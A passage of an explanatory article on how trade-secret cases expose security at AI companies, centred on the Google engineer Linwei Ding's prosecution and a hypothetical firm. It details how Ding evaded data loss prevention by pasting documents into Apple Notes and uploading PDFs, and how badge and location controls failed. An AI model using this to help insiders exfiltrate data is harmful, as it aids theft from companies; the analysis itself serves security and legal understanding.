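# What trade-secret prosecutions and lawsuits reveal about security at AI companies

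## What a trade-secret case makes public about a company's security

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Unlike a patent, it needs no registration, and its legal protection ends when the secrecy does. AI companies keep much of their most valuable work as trade secrets, including source code, chip designs, methods of preparing training data, and model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. When someone takes such material, US federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges, as they did against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. The company can also sue, as Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued both a departing engineer and OpenAI, the competitor that had offered the engineer a job.

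The accused in these cases is usually an insider, an employee or contractor with legitimate access to the company's systems. AI companies publish a fair amount about the controls they have, or intend to have, against insiders. They rarely publish an account of how an insider got around those controls, including which files were taken, by what path, and how long it took anyone to notice, because it would help the next thief and worry customers. Such accounts do appear in court papers, sometimes with dates, file counts and the name of the program the insider used. A trade secret's owner must show that it guarded the information and that the defendant got it anyway, which is hard to do without describing the security and how the defendant got past it.

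### Two crimes and a civil claim

The federal trade-secret rules are in one chapter of the US criminal code. Congress created two crimes there in 1996, and in 2016 it gave trade-secret owners the right to sue. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, includes the chapter in its database of national laws.

The ordinary crime is theft of trade secrets, section 1832. The elements are easiest to read in the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Prosecutors must prove, beyond a reasonable doubt, that:

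- the defendant meant to turn a trade secret to the economic gain of somebody who does not own it;
- the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce;
- the defendant intended or knew that the offence would injure an owner of the secret;
- the defendant knowingly stole it, copied or uploaded it without authorization, or received it knowing that someone had stolen it.

An individual faces up to ten years in prison.

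Economic espionage, under section 1831, requires a foreign motive instead of a commercial one. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government, its agent, or a "foreign instrumentality", meaning a body that such a government substantially owns or controls. They don't have to show that the benefit would be economic or that the defendant expected to hurt the owner. The maximum prison sentence rises to fifteen years.

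The civil claim, section 1836, comes from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. In *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc*, a Ninth Circuit decision about two DNA-sequencing companies, Judge Johnstone (2025) restated that the owner must prove that it possessed a trade secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that the misappropriation caused or threatened damage. The owner must show that each is more likely than not, the ordinary civil standard. Misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. Reverse engineering and independent invention are lawful under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021).

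That same section defines "trade secret" for both crimes and for the civil claim. Almost any business or technical information, including code and designs, can qualify if it derives economic value from not being generally known or readily ascertainable, and if the owner "has taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret". The second condition makes the owner's security an issue in court.

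The public may learn less about the owner's security controls when prosecutors charge only attempt or conspiracy. For those offences, the model instructions do not require proof that the information really was a trade secret, only that the defendant reasonably believed it was. Prosecutors can therefore make their case with much less evidence about the controls.

### Why the owner has to describe its security

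Congress did not list the measures that count as reasonable, so owners and prosecutors tend to list every measure the owner took. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Ding, for instance, has seven numbered paragraphs on Google's controls before the first alleged upload. Civil judges sometimes order owners to describe their measures. In the DNA-sequencing case, the trial judge ordered Quintara to state how it had kept each claimed trade secret confidential.

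An invented example shows how this plays out. Larkfield, a company of 300 people, trains language models. In March an engineer emails forty documents on how Larkfield filters its training data to her private address. This is exfiltration, moving data out of a company's systems without permission. Larkfield finds out in June and sues in August. (The three months from March to June are the detection lag. The two months from June to August, when the theft first enters a public record, are the disclosure lag.)

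Larkfield's lawyers start with what makes the company look careful. The engineer signed a confidentiality agreement. The company had access control, the settings that determine which accounts can open which files, and data loss prevention, software that logs, flags or blocks transfers of company data to outside destinations. But Larkfield must also prove that she took the documents, and its best evidence is the software's log of her forty emails, which also shows that the software didn't block any of them.

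The engineer's lawyer can now ask why the company set the software to log attachments but not block them, who was supposed to read the log between March and June, and why 240 people could open documents that perhaps twenty needed. If the jury decides that Larkfield's security measures were not reasonable, the documents were never trade secrets, and the claim fails even if she copied every page.

In a civil case, the lawyer can also seek evidence through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery can reach internal emails, audit results and earlier incidents that Larkfield would never have volunteered. A criminal defendant has more limited tools, mainly the evidence that prosecutors turn over and the cross-examination of the company's staff.

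"Reasonable" is a modest standard for security measures. If the law required perfect security, no victim of a real theft would have a claim, because the thief had defeated the victim's measures. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))* adds that prosecutors need not "prove a negative", namely that nobody ever disclosed the secret. A jury's finding that a company's measures were reasonable therefore does not show that they were good, still less that they could stop a foreign intelligence service.

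A trade-secret case is also limited in scope, because the dispute is about the measures around the information that the owner claims as its secret. Suppose Larkfield keeps its model weights on separate servers that only eight people can reach. Those servers may never come up in the case, because the engineer took no weights. A case about training documents is therefore poor evidence of how well or badly the same company guards its weights.

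### How much each kind of paper is worth

News stories use the phrase "court documents show" for everything from a lawyer's opening accusation to a fact that a jury accepted after a three-week trial. The table lists the main documents in rough order of evidentiary weight, from least to most.

| Paper | Who writes it | Under oath? | Has the other side tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil complaint | The owner's lawyers | Usually not | No |
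| Indictment | Prosecutors, with a grand jury's vote | The witnesses before the grand jury are; the document is not | No |
| Declaration or affidavit | A witness, normally with a lawyer's help | Yes | Only if the other side answers it or questions the witness |
| Forensic report | A company investigator or hired expert | Often, through a declaration that goes with it | Sometimes, through a rival expert |
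| Trial testimony | A witness, answering lawyers' questions | Yes | Yes, in cross-examination |
| Verdict | Jurors | It rests on sworn evidence | Yes, subject to appeal |
| Judge's ruling | A judge | Depends on the stage | Depends on the stage |

Complaints and indictments can be very detailed, but they contain allegations. The lawyer who signs a complaint vouches that the facts have support, or probably will after discovery, and a grand jury needs only probable cause and hears no defence. Some owners also swear to the complaint, which lawyers call verifying it. Owners must file a verified complaint or an affidavit to seek a civil seizure, an order under section 1836 that lets federal officers take property before the defendant has heard of the case. Judges can grant one only in extraordinary circumstances and on "specific facts", for example that the defendant would otherwise hide or destroy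 the material. Owners who apply therefore have a strong reason to file precise, sworn detail early, though all of it comes from one side.

Declarations supply much of the evidence in the first weeks of a civil suit, when the owner asks for an emergency order and nobody has yet questioned a witness. The most useful declaration is one from the company's own security investigator, who can describe the logs first-hand. A forensic report covers the same material in more detail, but it can also miss transfers, because software logs only those it was configured to log. A report that lists forty emails doesn't rule out that someone also took a hundred photographs of a screen.

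A judge may also act on an expert's inference long before trial. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes how the self-driving company WeRide won a preliminary injunction in 2019 against a start-up that WeRide's former chief executive had allegedly founded with copied code. WeRide could not yet compare the two code bases, so its expert argued that nobody could have independently built what the start-up demonstrated ten weeks after another former employee left WeRide. The start-up had also mounted its radar in the same place as WeRide, unlike most competitors. The judge found this sufficient for the injunction. It is decent circumstantial evidence that the start-up used WeRide's code, but the judge's decision was not a finding after trial.

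Trial testimony is the first point at which opposing counsel is certain to have a chance to question the company's witnesses. A security manager who testifies that the company "monitors" transfers can expect to be asked how many alerts her team opened in the month in question. A guilty plea avoids that questioning, but the defendant admits certain facts in open court. Admissions that go against the speaker's own interest deserve more trust than a ranking by type of source would give them. If Larkfield concedes that nobody read the log for three months, that is better evidence than a long description by its lawyers of how good its monitoring is.

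A verdict is authoritative, but it explains little about how the jury reached it. A jury that convicts someone of completed theft must have accepted that the owner's security measures were reasonable, because the legal definition of a trade secret requires it. An acquittal is harder to interpret, since jurors may have doubted the measures, the value of the information, the defendant's intent or something else, and they don't normally say which. Courts can also overturn verdicts for reasons unrelated to the facts. The National Law Review's *A $40 Million Jury Instruction Error Sends Trade Secret Dispute Back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out an award to Comet Technologies, over one judge's dissent, because the trial judge had misinstructed jurors on which side had to prove whether the secrets were "readily ascertainable".

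Judges' rulings are the hardest court papers to interpret, because judges often assume facts without deciding them. On a motion to dismiss, the judge takes the complaint's allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling's account of events is no more reliable than the complaint. On a preliminary injunction, the judge estimates who is likely to win, mostly from declarations. When a convicted defendant asks for an acquittal despite the verdict, the judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, may not weigh the credibility of witnesses, and asks only whether any rational jury could have convicted. A judge may therefore uphold a conviction while thinking the company's security was very poor. Rulings in which the judge heard witnesses and made findings of fact are the most useful, but they are scarce in cases about AI companies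 because so many end early.

### What stays out of the record, and by which rule

Owners have long feared that a trial would disclose their trade secrets. *1139. Confidentiality*, an archived page of Department of Justice guidance for prosecutors, describes victims who want the thief punished but have this fear. Congress responded with section 1835, which requires judges, in prosecutions and other proceedings under the chapter, to make whatever orders are necessary and appropriate to keep trade secrets confidential. It also lets the government appeal immediately if a judge orders disclosure. Since 2016, a judge also may not order the disclosure of anything the owner asserts to be a trade secret without first letting the owner argue, under seal, for keeping it confidential. Crouch (2016), a law professor who writes on patents, noted that this provision might govern how federal trial judges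 handle trade secrets in all cases, depending on how they interpret it. Judges can also close part of a criminal trial. In 1974, a federal appeals court allowed this where openness would probably cause irreparable injury and closing the courtroom would barely disrupt the proceedings.

Section 1835, though, protects trade secrets, such as the filtering method in Larkfield's forty documents. The fact that nobody read the email log is not obviously a trade secret, although Larkfield could argue that details of its defences are confidential in their own right. This largely explains why the stolen information gets only a vague phrase in these case files, while the account of how it left the company may run for pages.

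Most material exchanged in discovery never becomes public. Judges grant protective orders fairly freely, and these limit what each side may do with the other's documents. Sealing a filing, which keeps all or part of it from the public, usually requires meeting a much stricter test, according to a study of the case law from the U.S. Courts, because the public has a presumptive right to see judicial records. In practice, whether a document becomes public depends on whether anybody files it. Larkfield's internal report on the leak could go to the engineer's lawyers and remain private unless one side attaches it to a motion or shows it to a witness at trial.

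Even for filed papers, somebody has to defend the presumption of public access. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has pointed out in a passage quoted by JD Supra that most litigants have no incentive to protect public access, so judges must weigh sealing line by line. This seems right, and it applies with some force to lawsuits between AI companies, where both sides have secrets in the file and neither gains from making it public. But the Fifth Circuit's view does not bind judges in California, and a judge with a full calendar may not examine a sealing request closely when both parties agree to it.

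An owner that is careless about sealing can weaken its claim to trade-secret protection. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, discusses WorldVue, a company whose case was dismissed after it had revealed information in open court. Because its secrets are now on the public record, WorldVue may struggle to show that it took reasonable measures to protect them. The need to show reasonable measures therefore gives an owner reason to redact its filings as well as to describe its security.

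A company that sues under California's trade-secret statute must identify the secret "with reasonable particularity" before it can begin discovery on it. The federal act doesn't require this before discovery. In *Quintara*, the trial judge applied the California rule to a purely federal claim and struck nine of the company's eleven listed secrets for vagueness. The Ninth Circuit reversed that in August 2025, holding that whether an owner has identified its secret precisely enough is normally a question for summary judgment or trial. It left open whether the California rule binds federal judges who hear claims under California law. The public sees little of these identifications. Quintara filed its list under seal, including the required explanation of how it kept each item secret. A more precise description helps rivals know where to look, so owners tend to be vague in public and specific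 only under seal.

The largest gaps in the public record arise without a judge's order. A settlement can end a civil case before discovery produces any evidence, or before either side files that evidence in court, and its terms are usually private. A guilty plea avoids a trial at which the company's security staff could be cross-examined. Trade-secret owners also choose whether to sue, which affects how representative the public cases are. Many employment contracts send disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker hears the case behind closed doors. If Larkfield's engineer had signed such a contract, the company might have recovered its forty documents without any public record of how they got out.

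## United States v. Ding: how the files left Google and how Google found out

The case against Google engineer Linwei Ding unfolded in public, with no settlement or arbitration clause to keep it private. Federal prosecutors in San Francisco obtained two indictments against him, and Google's security staff testified at his trial. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, a jury convicted him in January 2026, the judge later threw out half of the convictions and sentenced him to just under a year in prison, and he is appealing.

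The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), filed on 5 March that year, had four counts of trade-secret theft. The superseding indictment, which replaced it on 4 February 2025, had seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Prosecutors also roughly doubled their count of the files and added a passage on Ding's plans to work with Chinese government bodies. They barely changed their description of Google's controls or of how Google found out. Almost the only change there was the addition of "by Google" to the statement that one method had helped Ding "evade immediate detection". If prosecutors learned of lapses at Google between the two filings, they left them out of the charges. They had little reason to include them, since a theft conviction required proof that Google's measures were reasonable.

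### What Ding took

All seven categories of alleged trade secrets concern chips, or the machines and software that join chips into a supercomputer. Three are about the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs. They cover the specifications of the chip's four main components, the design and performance of TPU machines and systems, and the software that lets TPUs communicate and divides work among them. Two are about graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys from another company, so the claimed secrets are its custom GPU machines and the software that manages them. The remaining two cover a chip component and the software for Google's SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between servers.

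None of the categories covers the weights, training data or code of a model such as Gemini. According to prosecutors, Ding's job also let him see confidential information about the AI models that ran in the data centres, but they did not charge him with taking any of it. The case is therefore evidence about how Google guarded design documents, not model weights.

The 2024 indictment named versions 4 and 6 of the TPU and had a separate count for the cluster management system, the software that assigns tasks across a whole data centre. The list prosecutors made public in 2025 was longer, but it omitted the version numbers and gave the cluster management system no category of its own.

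Published figures for the size of the theft range from 105 documents to 14,000 files, and nearly all are right because they count different things. Prosecutors said Ding uploaded 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They claimed trade secrets in only 105 of those documents. The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy that covered the trial at length, counts 2,425 pages of alleged trade secrets, presumably from the same 105 documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives "more than two thousand pages", which is consistent with that count.

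| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in Ding's personal cloud account, as first charged | U.S. Department of Justice, March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | The same account and the same dates, as charged later | Department of Justice, February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Prosecutors' fuller count of the same uploads | Courthouse News |
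| 105 documents | The documents in which prosecutors claimed trade secrets | Courthouse News |
| 2,425 pages | The pages in which they claimed trade secrets | The Wire China |
| 66 files | A later upload to a different account, in December 2023 | The Wire China |

Prosecutors did not explain why the count rose from 500 files to 1,000. The FBI had already searched the account in January 2024, so the most likely reason is that someone had reviewed more of its contents by 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports over 14,000 files, which looks like a mistake because other reports give that figure as pages. The jury convicted Ding on all seven categories, but it did not necessarily accept all 105 documents as trade secrets.

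### Out through Apple Notes

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. Prosecutors alleged that he uploaded files at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied material from internal documents into Apple Notes on his company MacBook, converted the notes into PDF files, and uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account.

Ding copied text or took screenshots, 4,374 in all, from Google's intranet, according to The Wire China's report on the trial. He had used Apple Notes since his first day at the company for both work and private matters, including a summary of a self-help book. His lawyers argued that the files were personal notes to help him remember what he had worked on. On 21 May he uploaded 129 files. By July the total was nearly 600, including 55 of the 105 documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets.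 In their opening statement, prosecutors described a second batch of trade-secret documents in 2023, Bloomberg Government reported.

Ding spent much of the time between those batches in China, from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023. The chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young AI software company, had begun emailing him in June 2022 about a job as its chief technology officer, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. While in China, Ding joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. Prosecutors alleged that he never told Google about the company. They did not say whether Google knew he was abroad, whether he was on leave or working remotely, or what he could access on Google's network from there. If he uploaded one batch before the trip and one after, Google's limits on access from China may not have mattered until his next visit.

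Google's data loss prevention software apparently missed these uploads because the material had first been pasted into Apple Notes. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reported a Google security manager's testimony that cutting and pasting removed information identifying Google as the author. According to The Wire China, Matt Linton, a member of the team that investigated Ding, told the jury that Google's flagging program, WebProtect, relied on details that accompany a document, such as the author's Google identifier or the internal folder it came from, and that a new PDF made from a note had neither.

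Google's security staff also pointed to the volume of activity. Software that tracks uploads and downloads on company devices logs six million events a day, and a broader activity log called Santa collects about three trillion data points. By comparison, 129 files is a tiny number.

These explanations are plausible but incomplete. Investigators later found that many of the files Ding uploaded had names matching Google's internal codenames for its most advanced AI chips. A rule that searched file names for those codenames should have caught them, regardless of what Ding had stripped from the contents. A rule that flagged any engineer who sent 129 PDFs to a personal account in a day should also have caught them, though it would presumably have flagged many innocent people too. It is unclear whether Google had rules like these. Ding may also have escaped notice because he uploaded the files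 to Google's own cloud service, where Google's staff presumably send files all the time.

On 19 August 2023, after the uploads that prosecutors charged, Ding uploaded a product video to his personal account and let anyone with the link watch it, according to activity logs from his work laptop. Neither indictment mentions this upload. By then he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups. Three days after the upload, a MiraclePlus executive opened the video. Prosecutors told the jury that the product in it was Google's technology. Google therefore had a log entry of an outside investor watching the video four months before anyone at Google reviewed Ding's past activity.

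### An interview, then a tip

Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing on 24 November 2023. On 2 December, still in China, he uploaded more files from Google's network, this time to a second personal account, and Google noticed. The Wire China reports that there were 66 files and that some contained information about Google employees, which made the security team suspect he was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. That information is apparently why this upload drew attention when an earlier upload of 129 files in one day had not. Prosecutors did not say whether Ding had used Apple Notes again. If he hadn't, the files would have kept the details that WebProtect checked for.

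Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, questioned Ding by video on 8 December at nine in the morning in California, which was one in the morning in China. Fuller testified that Ding did not seem to be in the office, because the room was very dark and Ding was putting on his glasses as the call began. According to the indictment, Ding said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. Fuller closed the case after Ding signed what Google calls a self-deletion affidavit, which stated that he had searched his devices and accounts for non-public Google information and had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies".

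The earlier files were still in Ding's first account. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. Later that month he downloaded the alleged trade secrets from the account to his own computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of trial evidence. The department dates the download to less than two weeks before he resigned by email on 26 December, so he must have made it after signing the affidavit. Neither indictment mentions the download. Google's staff monitoring probably would not have covered it, because the account and the computer both belonged to Ding.

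Two days after Ding resigned, Google's logs recorded him trying to open a series of internal documents, some of which he had no permission to view. That night, Google learned about the Beijing pitch. The indictments give the date as "on or about" 29 December and do not say how Google found out. The Wire China reports that the information came from an unknown source outside the company.

Google suspended Ding's network access about an hour after the tip. At 7:30 the next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in, but failed. Half an hour later he deleted thousands of PDFs from his work laptop and emptied the trash folder. Google locked the laptop remotely half an hour after that. The indictments describe the suspension and the lock in a single sentence, but the magazine's timings put them most of a night apart. The delay probably did little harm to the investigation,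 because the uploaded copies survived in his cloud account and Google had logs of the deletions.

Google then searched Ding's past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Its investigators also reviewed footage from the entrance to his building and saw another employee scan Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, when he was in China. That employee, his intern, told the jury that Ding had not mentioned raising money for a start-up. She also testified that it was not uncommon for employees to swipe badges for one another after Google told them in 2023 to return to the office.

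Google's security staff collected Ding's laptop and phone from his house on 4 January 2024, and the company referred the case to the FBI the next day, two days before his flight. According to Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), eighteen officers and agents came at about 6 a.m. on Saturday 6 January and broke down the door with a battering ram. They then held Ding for more than three hours, mostly in a car, where two FBI agents questioned him.

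Chhabria ruled that Ding was effectively in custody and that the agents should have warned him of his right to stay silent. Prosecutors therefore could not use his answers, but they could use the contents of his devices because he had given up the passwords voluntarily. According to court papers quoted by The Wire China, Ding told the agents that he had taken the notes only for his career and that he understood "confidential" to mean confidential from competitors.

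On 13 January the FBI searched both cloud accounts and, according to the superseding indictment, found more than 1,000 files containing confidential Google information in the first account. At trial, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the alleged secrets to anyone else.

### Google's controls beside the events

The left-hand column below lists the protections that prosecutors credited to Google in both indictments.

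| Control, as alleged | What happened |
|---|---|
| Guards, entrance cameras and badge readers | A colleague scanned Ding's badge while he was in China. Investigators checked the footage on 29 December. |
| Advance registration and escorts for guests | Ding entered on a guest badge the morning after Google suspended his network access. |
| Device authentication and two-factor login | Ding used his own account and his company laptop, so these checks had nothing to catch. |
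| Data loss prevention, and logs of transfers to services such as Google Drive | Google apparently did not examine the 2022–23 uploads until late December 2023. It caught the upload of 2 December within six days. |
| "Impossible Location Signal", an alert to the security team when an employee's badge and login appear in different places | Ding was in China on three days when his badge was in use at his office in the United States. Prosecutors mentioned no alert. |
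| Limits on network access for employees in certain countries, such as China, North Korea and Iran | Ding uploaded files from China on 2 December. |
| Access to sensitive information by job duties | Ding's duties covered the data centres, so he had access. He could not open some other documents on 28 December. |
| Confidentiality agreement, code of conduct and training | Ding signed the agreement and the code in 2019, and told Google about neither of his Chinese companies. |

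Ding seems to have understood the confidentiality rules. In August 2022, the chairman of Rongshu asked him on WeChat whether material on Google's intranet was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job.

Prosecutors said only that the data loss prevention system "monitored and logged certain data transfers". They did not claim that it blocked anything, or say which transfers it left out. The phrase "evade immediate detection" could equally mean that the system raised no alert or that nobody followed up on its alerts. Linton's testimony suggests that there was no alert. The logs did not stop Ding at the time, but Google could later use them to reconstruct a year of uploads.

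The location alert is harder to judge. It depended on Ding's account connecting from a Chinese internet address around when a colleague scanned his badge. Prosecutors did not say whether he connected on those three days, or what address Google saw if he did. Software that routes a connection through another country could have hidden his location. The Wire China reports that Google should have known from the laptop's address that he was in China and failed to flag the mismatch, but does not attribute this to a witness. One of the badge scans does count against Google, because it took place on 8 December, the day of the video interview in which Fuller had the impression that Ding was not in the office. Checking the badge log against the address of that call might well have exposed the deception three weeks earlier.

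Ding's upload of 2 December also shows that the limits on access from China did not stop an employee from sending company files to a personal account. Perhaps Google restricted only its more sensitive systems, or perhaps it did not know where he was. Google told employees to report remote work from abroad, so it may have relied partly on their honesty to know where they were.

Google's weakest decision, on the public evidence, was to close the case after the December interview. Three weeks later the company searched Ding's activity history and found the earlier uploads, and nothing suggests that those logs were less available on 8 December. Prosecutors did not explain why the interview didn't lead to a wider search. Fuller may have thought this was a routine case of someone looking for a new job. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, told The Wire China that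 the Google security team's work on insider threats was "horrific". That seems too harsh for 2022, when Ding had disguised the files, but more reasonable for the interview. Google knew that Ding had copied its files to a personal account, and its investigator had doubts about where he was, yet the company took his word that he had deleted everything.

It is also unclear whether Google would have caught Ding without the tip. Neither indictment mentions a routine check of what departing employees have transferred, though the tip came only two days after he resigned, which left little time for one. Ten days later he would probably have been in Beijing. The information had been public for a month. The day after the pitch, MiraclePlus had published a write-up that included Ding's name and the claim that he had built a computing platform at Google.

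The two sides also disagreed about how many people could open the documents. Prosecutors alleged that Google restricted all seven categories to employees whose duties related to the subject. In closing arguments, Ding's lawyers told the jury that over 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

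## The Ding trial: did Google protect its secrets reasonably?

At Ding's trial in January 2026, his lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to keep the documents about its most advanced chips secret, so they were not trade secrets. They said 160,000 employees had been able to open the documents. That would have been most of the workforce, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed roughly 180,000 people then. The jury rejected the argument after about three hours, and Judge Vince Chhabria later let the theft convictions stand, but neither decision shows that the figure was wrong.

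### The defence case

Lora Krsulich gave the defence's opening statement on 12 January. She told the jurors that being a bad employee is not a crime. According to Bloomberg Government, she also said that the 105 documents were not secret, that Google had not reasonably protected them and that secrecy did not make them valuable.

Her colleague Grant Fondo returned to the question of protection in his closing argument. He pointed to the number of people with access, documents that had no confidentiality notice, and a rating system that he said made no sense. "No one seemed to know what the system was," he told the jury, as Bloomberg Government reported. Krsulich had given an example of the opposite mistake, a cartoon labelled "Confidential". Both mistakes make labels less useful, because employees stop taking the label seriously when they see it on cartoons and may assume they can share a chip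 document that doesn't have one.

Fondo is unlikely to have invented the number, even though a closing argument is not evidence, because the jurors had just sat through the trial and prosecutors could object. But he claimed this level of access for "many" of the 105 documents, which could mean thirty or ninety. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes the 160,000 as employees and contractors, while the outlet's report from the day before mentioned only employees. The number also includes everyone who could open the documents, whether or not they did.

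The claim is hard to reconcile with the indictments, in which prosecutors alleged that Google limited access to all seven categories of secrets to people whose duties related to them. The claim and the allegation may both be partly true. Ding copied much of his material from Moma, Google's intranet, which presumably has explanatory pages that any employee can read. Google may have restricted access to the chip designs themselves but not to documents about them.

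Wide access inside a company does not automatically end legal protection. Protection depends on whether outsiders who could profit from the information know it or can easily get it, and an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement is not an outsider. But giving 160,000 people access is still a security risk, because any of them could have done what Ding did. An engineer who opened a chip document unrelated to his work would not have looked unusual.

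The coverage does not record the defence arguing that Google's monitoring was inadequate, although Google had missed a year of uploads. Ding's lawyers probably had good reason to avoid that argument. They said he had taken notes and made copies of his work as many employees do (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer accused of stealing AI secrets was 'brazen' liar, US says*). Discussing why Google's software missed the files would have reminded jurors that he pasted them into Apple Notes first.

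Ding's lawyers also had to be careful about how they attacked Google. On the third day, Chhabria warned them that portraying Google and the government as working together created a "grave danger" that he would admit Ding's interview with the FBI, which he had earlier suppressed. Law360's *USA v. Ding*, a set of summaries of its trial coverage, does not identify the questions that prompted the warning. The warning may have made the cross-examination of Google's witnesses gentler.

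The defence also disputed the documents' value and secrecy, and Ding's intent. Krsulich said that Google had already published much of the technology in patents, and that the value lay in the billions of dollars Google spent on building it. She compared what Ding had copied to a single piece of a complex puzzle. Steve Novak, a defence expert who reviewed the 105 documents, testified that he found it "very implausible" that someone could use them to replicate Google's system or even parts of it, according to The Wire China. Before the trial, prosecutors had tried to exclude another defence expert, Isaac Pflaum of the consultancy Quandary Peak Research. Miller (2025), in *Expert defends finding that Chinese national didn’t steal trade secrets from Google*, reports that Pflaum had concluded Ding took no AI trade secrets that could help start-ups in China. On intent, Fondo said that Ding had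 never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them.

### The prosecution's answer

The prosecutors' strongest reply concerned the technology's value. They questioned a computer science professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to show that Google's technology was nonpublic and extremely valuable. In her closing argument, Assistant US Attorney Molly Priedeman said that, according to the government's experts, the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google over ten years and millions of dollars to build. This is compatible with most of what Novak said, because documents can save a competitor years of work without being enough to rebuild the whole system. The legal test requires only that the documents have some economic value because they are secret. The professor's testimony also counters part of the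 patent argument, since a company can patent the outline of a system and keep the engineering details secret.

To prove that Ding meant to profit, Priedeman argued that he uploaded more documents when potential investors in China wanted more technical detail. One exhibit that fits this argument well shows a consultant telling Ding in April 2023 that the investment firm Sinovation Ventures had turned him down because "many technical points still weren't covered". The charged uploads continued until 2 May. The argument works less well for the first batch, because Ding had uploaded 55 of the 105 documents by July 2022, months before he began meeting investors. He was by then negotiating for a job as a chief technology officer, though.

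The most damaging evidence was probably about Ding's lies. MiraclePlus, the Chinese start-up programme, asked applicants for references, and Ding named a Google vice president, Aamer Mahmood, whom he had never met. Prosecutors said Ding created the email address he gave for Mahmood and used it to answer MiraclePlus. The day before a planned reference call, he downloaded Voicemod, a program that changes a speaker's voice in real time. An FBI agent described the fake account and the software to the jury on 15 January. Ding had installed Voicemod on his work laptop, so Google apparently allowed engineers to install such consumer software, or at least didn't stop him.

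None of this answers Fondo's argument about access and labels. Reports of the closing arguments include no direct reply from prosecutors to the 160,000 figure, though they may well have given one. Prosecutors did have evidence from Google's security staff about its logs and flagging software, the confidentiality agreement Ding had signed, and his WeChat message acknowledging that documents on Google's intranet were confidential. The message shows that Ding knew this, but it doesn't show whether Google took reasonable measures to protect the documents.

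Google's staff testified that Ding's copying and pasting had removed the details their software relied on. This gave the jury a reason to blame him rather than Google for the missed uploads, which helped both the company and the prosecutors, who needed to prove that Google had been careful. But Ding had kept notes in the same app since his first day. If this was an ordinary habit, as his lawyers argued, the gap in Google's software was worse than its witnesses suggested, because an employee could have evaded detection by accident.

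The experts described in news reports testified about the technology, its value and Chinese policy. No report mentions an independent security expert for either side. The jurors therefore seem to have heard no one compare Google's controls with those of similar companies, and to have had to judge what was reasonable from Google employees' testimony and the lawyers' arguments.

### What the verdict establishes

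On 29 January the jury found Ding guilty of all seven counts of theft and all seven of economic espionage. To convict him of theft, the jurors had to find that he had taken at least one real trade secret in each category, and therefore that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect it. They reached this finding after hearing the defence argue the contrary.

However, the finding doesn't necessarily mean that Google reasonably protected every document. Each theft count covered a whole category of documents. If Google had left fourteen of the fifteen documents in a category open to nearly everybody, the jurors could have rejected those fourteen and still convicted Ding because of the fifteenth. The jurors were asked to mark on the verdict form which documents they believed were trade secrets that he had stolen. The completed form would therefore show whether they drew such distinctions,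 but the U.S. Department of Justice announced only the counts and categories. The jurors had about three hours for 105 documents, which is less than two minutes for each even if they discussed nothing else, so it is very unlikely that they examined the access settings one document at a time.

The law required Google only to take reasonable measures to protect its secrets, and Google could meet that standard even though its controls had failed to stop Ding. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether those controls were good enough to stop a determined insider.

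News coverage can make a conviction look like a success for the victim's security. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* correctly says that the later ruling on espionage does not exonerate Google's security. But it describes Google as having "detected the exfiltration" without mentioning that an outside tip led the company to look for the earlier uploads.

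### Why Chhabria upheld the theft convictions

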